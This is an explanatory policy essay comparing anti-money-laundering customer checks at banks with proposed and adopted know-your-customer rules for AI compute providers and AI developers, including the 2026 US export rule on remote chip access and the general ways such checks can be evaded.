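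The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that authorities seize or freeze probably around 0.2% of laundered money. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. Both the criminal total and the compliance costs are rough global estimates, so the ratio could be well off, but it would have to be off by a factor of a hundred before recoveries covered the costs.

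If seizures were the only benefit, FinCEN's 0.6% would look hopeless, because a single US rule would have to achieve, within the United States, at least six times what Pol credits to the entire system worldwide. Defenders of the rule have to argue that seizures are the wrong measure. Criminals who expect questions may give up a scheme or pay more to carry it out, and statistics on recovered money don't include the crimes this prevents. Bank records also help investigators build cases, which can lead to prison sentences that those statistics omit too.

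This reply is correct about what Pol's ratio leaves out, but it does not give the missing number. The TD Bank case offers a little evidence for both sides. Launderers bribed tellers to falsify reports, so they must have thought accurate reports would hurt them. But the tellers accepted gift cards as bribes, so the reporting requirement can't have been much of an obstacle.

### Customers who are not worth the risk

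A bank that misjudges a customer can face heavy fines. The BSA allows fines of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering program (Monaco, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*). Ten years at that rate comes to about $1.8 billion. The Justice Department first sought the maximum in its case against TD Bank.

A small money transfer shop might bring a bank a few thousand dollars a year in fees. Enhanced checks might cost more than that, and if the shop turns out to be laundering money, the bank will have to explain itself to examiners. Closing the account costs almost nothing. A bank that applies this reasoning to all its accounts ends up dropping whole categories of customer without looking at them individually, which is known as de-risking. This reasoning is also consistent with what Findley and his colleagues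 saw, since refusing a risky customer is easier than checking one.

GAO surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico for a 2018 report. An estimated 80% had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. The same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew heavier regulatory oversight. Some of the closures were surely justified, since a lot of money laundering takes place along the border. The second figure is more troubling because it reflects banks' fear of their examiners more than anything the customers did.

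De-risking can also defeat its own purpose. A shop that loses its bank account may turn to cash or to a less careful bank, where its payments are harder to trace.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

FATF changed its standards in February 2025, partly to discourage this sort of overcaution. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is lower (FATF, 2025). Measures must be "proportionate" to risk, which replaced "commensurate". Supervisors must look at what a bank has done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it to do more than necessary. Dealing with a customer remotely now counts as a possible sign of higher risk only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions.

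FATF pointed out that about 1.4 billion people have no bank account. Many would still lack one without the rules, because they have little money or live far from a bank. The revisions should help most where paperwork is the obstacle, if banks believe their supervisors. In June 2025, FATF followed the revisions with updated, non-binding guidance that collects countries' experiences, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) explains.

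In the United States, FinCEN proposed a more direct remedy in April 2026. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes "establishing" a program (designing it and keeping the design current) from "maintaining" it (carrying it out). FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action against a bank that has established a proper program unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure to maintain it. Bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action of their own. Auditors and examiners could not substitute their own judgment for a bank's reasonable judgment. Banks would direct more resources to higher-risk customers and fewer to lower-risk ones.

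The comment period closed on June 9, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July. FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The proposal would leave the duties to keep a risk profile and monitor accounts substantially the same.

FinCEN's (2026) proposal cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint about a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in supervision. If banks spend their time defending every file to an examiner, they have less time to examine an importer whose cash deposits have just doubled. A bank that no longer fears punishment for failing to catch one suspicious payment might also keep a money transfer shop as a customer.

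It is hard to decide what counts as a lower risk. TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored to save money, and a bank that wanted to do the same under the new rule could describe those transactions as low-risk and its choice as a sensible use of resources. A failure on TD Bank's scale would presumably still count as systemic, or as a defect in the program's design. A smaller failure would be harder to challenge, because the examiner would have to show that the bank's judgment was unreasonable, and the evidence might be in the payments nobody monitored.

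## Applying customer checks to computing power and AI models

Developers train AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run together for weeks or months. Few can afford to build a data center for this, so most use a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, usually over the internet. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. But US compute providers had no duty to verify who their customers were, and a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them online.

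Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring compute providers to follow rules modeled on those for banks. They wanted to close the gap in the export rules and let the government know who was building the most capable models, which they feared could help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons.

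### Egan and Heim's proposal

A US bank must identify everyone who opens an account. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, by contrast, a provider would run full checks only on customers who use a very large amount of computing, measured in total arithmetic operations. They suggested starting at about the amount needed to train GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

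Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out roughly how many operations a customer has used. A common estimate for training GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H200 chip, released in 2024, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at 40% of its top speed. A customer would therefore need about 14 million chip-hours, or two months with 10,000 chips, to use that many operations and reach the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

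The customer would have to give the provider much of what it gives its bank, including proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names, birth dates and home addresses of its beneficial owners. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was renting any of it to others. It would check the answers against government registries and then monitor whether usage matched the stated purpose, much as a bank compares payments with a risk profile.

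Instead of filing suspicious activity reports (SARs), compute providers would report customers that matched a profile set by the government. The suggested warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain US goods;
- owners, directors or large flows of data linked to a country of concern;
- funding from an unclear source;
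- a request for far more computing than the leading models of the day require.

The funding question resembles the source-of-funds check in the withdrawn 1998 proposal for banks. It is easier to defend here because only a small number of companies spending tens of millions of dollars would have to answer it, rather than everyone with a checking account.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could make a provider cut off a customer. Egan and Heim also want real penalties, because banks largely ignored the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. They propose an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for the longer term.

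Egan and Heim expected the new federal registry of company owners to help expose shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted US companies from it. The threshold is also harder to set than it looked. Leading developers use more computing every year, so a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover more and more customers, which is a reason to raise it. But training methods also improve, and a developer who can reach the same capability with fewer operations is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim anticipated both trends and recommended regular reviews, but reviewers would still have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

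### What a provider can see

A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rents, what type they are, how they are connected and how long they run. Under normal cloud contracts, it is not allowed to look at the customer's code or data. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that cloud providers can use information they largely already have to establish how much computing a job has consumed and what type of job it is, such as training a large model or running a finished one. This information does not show what the model is for. A provider could tell that a customer had spent three months training a very large model, but might not be able to tell whether it was meant for designing proteins or writing advertisements.

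Banks can check a customer's explanation more easily than compute providers can. When an importer's cash deposits jump, the bank can see where the money went and ask for invoices. A compute provider can ask questions too, but it has little to check the answers against. Egan and Heim say more research is needed on "proof of training", a way for customers to demonstrate what they used the chips for without revealing the model.

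### The 2024 proposal

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write an identity rule for cloud companies, to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent US servers anonymously. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024, under President Biden, and called the required procedures "customer identification programs", the same name the bank rule uses.

| | Bank rules | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
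|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm must identify | Everyone who opens an account | Foreign customers |
| Information | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, means and source of payment, email address, phone number, internet addresses used |
| Owners of corporate customers | Anyone with 25% or more, plus one controller | Anyone with 25% or more, or with substantial control |
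| Keeping identity records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Middlemen | A bank may rely on checks by a regulated firm such as a brokerage | Foreign resellers must run their own identification programs |
| Supervision | Examinations by bank regulators | Yearly certification to Commerce |

The cloud list focuses more on how customers pay and connect than on who they are, which makes sense for tracing a hacker. Limiting the duty to foreigners would have saved less work than it seems, because a provider has to learn something about every customer to know which ones are foreign. A hacker abroad would also have had a reason to claim to be American.

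The proposal would also have required providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. This requirement came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 order that month, which removed the basis for the training reports, but left the 2021 order on identity checks in force. Commerce acted on rented computing in November 2026, but through export controls.

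### The rule of November 2026

Until then, Commerce had held that renting out computing power was not an export. It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Some companies' businesses relied on that position. Megaspeed International filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

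The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes a license requirement for advanced AI chips. Anyone who exports the chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS decides applications case by case. Recommendation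 systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, it needs a license at that point. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get one.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data center or across several that are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing, using whichever length gives the highest result. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. *BIS Publishes Bold New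 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is consistent with that figure.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that reaches 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 35,800 | 335 |

The B200 figures follow from a comparison by the think tank IFP, which implies that one B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200.

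Egan and Heim's threshold measures the total computing a customer has done, whereas TPP measures how fast its chips can compute. A Chinese company renting 750 H200s would stay under the TPP limit however long it kept them. Running the chips at 40% of top speed, it would need about two years to match the computing used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore leaves room for ordinary business and modest research but makes training a leading model very slow.

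### Headquarters and human owners

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. But the license requirement itself depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which can lead to quite different results from a bank's search for human owners.

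Suppose a Singapore company belongs to a large Shenzhen corporation in which no shareholder owns 25% or more. A US bank opening an account for the Singapore company would record one controller and no owners, but the headquarters test would cover the company because its ultimate parent is in China.

The results reverse if one person living in Shenzhen owns a Singapore-headquartered company that has no corporate parent. The bank would record that person's name, but the company would pass the headquarters test. The data center ought to find the owner through its due diligence, and would then have to consider whether the company is really run from China.

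The tests differ because they serve different purposes. Bank records should lead investigators to a person they can question. The Commerce Department is trying to keep computing power away from companies that a rival government could direct, so where a company is headquartered matters more than who its shareholders are. The weakness of the Commerce test is that a company can move its headquarters.

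BIS also began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The early effects look like the de-risking of money transfer shops. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks reportedly paused loans for data centers with Chinese tenants. Some of those shipments would presumably have gone to customers with no connection to China.

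### Checks by AI developers

Most people who use AI use a finished model through its developer's website or software, without renting chips. Some developers have started checking identities themselves.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks only some users to verify their identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user must photograph a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies and scans, which is stricter than the US rules for banks. Those rules let a bank accept a photocopied license as proof of a company owner's identity.

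Anthropic may still ban users who pass the check if they repeatedly break its rules, are under 18 or opened their accounts from an unsupported country.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber addresses a more specific problem, which is that a model good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), defenders should get these capabilities widely, but access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By April 2026 the participants included Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. OpenAI had also given US and British government institutes access to a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. For a related grant program, it looks for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws.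 Reputation therefore seems to matter a good deal, which favors large banks and security companies over talented newcomers.

Customers in OpenAI's program volunteer for extra checks to get a more powerful product, so honest users have a reason to cooperate. Banks impose extra checks on customers who look risky, such as the importer with the unusual cash deposits, and offer them no similar benefit.

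The main drawback for individuals is the loss of privacy. Egan and Heim could reasonably answer that their scheme would cover a few large companies, which have already given the same details to their banks. A Claude user who sends in a passport and a selfie gives up more privacy than those companies would. Anthropic leaves the images with an outside company, Persona, and says that it does not train models on them. Persona may use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within limits that Anthropic sets. This keeps copies off Anthropic's systems but makes Persona's systems a target. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside company that handled its customer support. A face and a passport number are much harder to change than a stolen password.

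### How far the comparison with banking holds

Banks can see their customers' transactions. A compute provider sees less than that, but a developer running its own model can see more, because every request passes through its systems in plain words. A bank has to guess why a customer sent $9,000 abroad, whereas someone who asks a model to help break into a hospital's network has stated the purpose. The developer is therefore in a better position to monitor customers, while the compute provider is mostly limited to identifying them.

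Banks also report suspected crimes, such as fraud and drug dealing. Breaking into computers is a crime too, so an AI developer may well have something comparable to report. But training a very large model is generally legal, so a computing provider that notices a customer doing it has no crime to suspect. Egan and Heim's proposal therefore relies on a government profile of high-risk customers. The 2026 rule gives data centers a clearer offense to look for, namely supplying too much computing to certain companies without a license.

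Sanctions lists are the easiest part of customer checks to transfer. Compute providers can screen names against the same lists banks use, and against the Entity List. This screening works about as well as it does in banking, in that it catches companies using their own names.

No body like FATF sets a common standard for compute providers or assesses how well countries meet it. The United States has some leverage because most advanced AI chips depend on US technology, just as dollar payments depend on US banks. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The United States can issue such a warning faster than FATF can list a country, but other governments have less reason to see it as fair.

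### Ways around the checks

A customer could spread its computing over several providers to stay below the threshold at each, just as launderers split cash deposits to avoid a report. Egan and Heim reply that this is awkward for training, which works best on one large group of closely connected chips. They also suggest that providers compare customer lists using cryptography that reveals only the names the lists share, although competitors would need to know that antitrust law allowed it.

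Splitting computing power across data centers is much easier for a company that only wants to run finished models, because separate copies do not need to communicate. Under the 2026 rule, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of two unconnected data centers, and neither rental would exceed 12,000,000 TPP. Export law forbids deliberate evasion, but enforcing that ban would require someone to notice that both data centers had the same customer.

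Resellers pose the same problem as stablecoin exchanges. A data center operator may know that it rents to a firm in Singapore without knowing who rents from that firm. The 2026 rule covers indirect access, so the operator must look beyond its direct customer. How many layers of customers it must check will probably depend on what BIS accepts as robust due diligence.

Egan and Heim also acknowledge that strict US rules could push customers toward foreign providers. The 2026 rule applies to US chips abroad, which limits customers' ability to avoid it by switching. But it still allows Chinese companies to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered US data centers.

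Smuggled chips avoid the checks. Nanos and his colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the totals include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good deal of computing in China has no provider that could check its customers under US rules.

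Downloadable models leave a similar gap in the developers' checks, because people can run them on their own computers without proving who they are. Identity checks can therefore restrict access to a dangerous capability only until a downloadable model has it too. That delay may still help defenders, who could use the time to repair their software.

A customer who passes every check may still intend harm, as the September 11 hijackers did. A hacker with no criminal record can show Anthropic a valid driver's license. But a verified name makes it harder for someone to return after a ban, and it gives investigators somewhere to start. Both benefits shrink if the hacker can persuade a relative to provide the passport and selfie instead.
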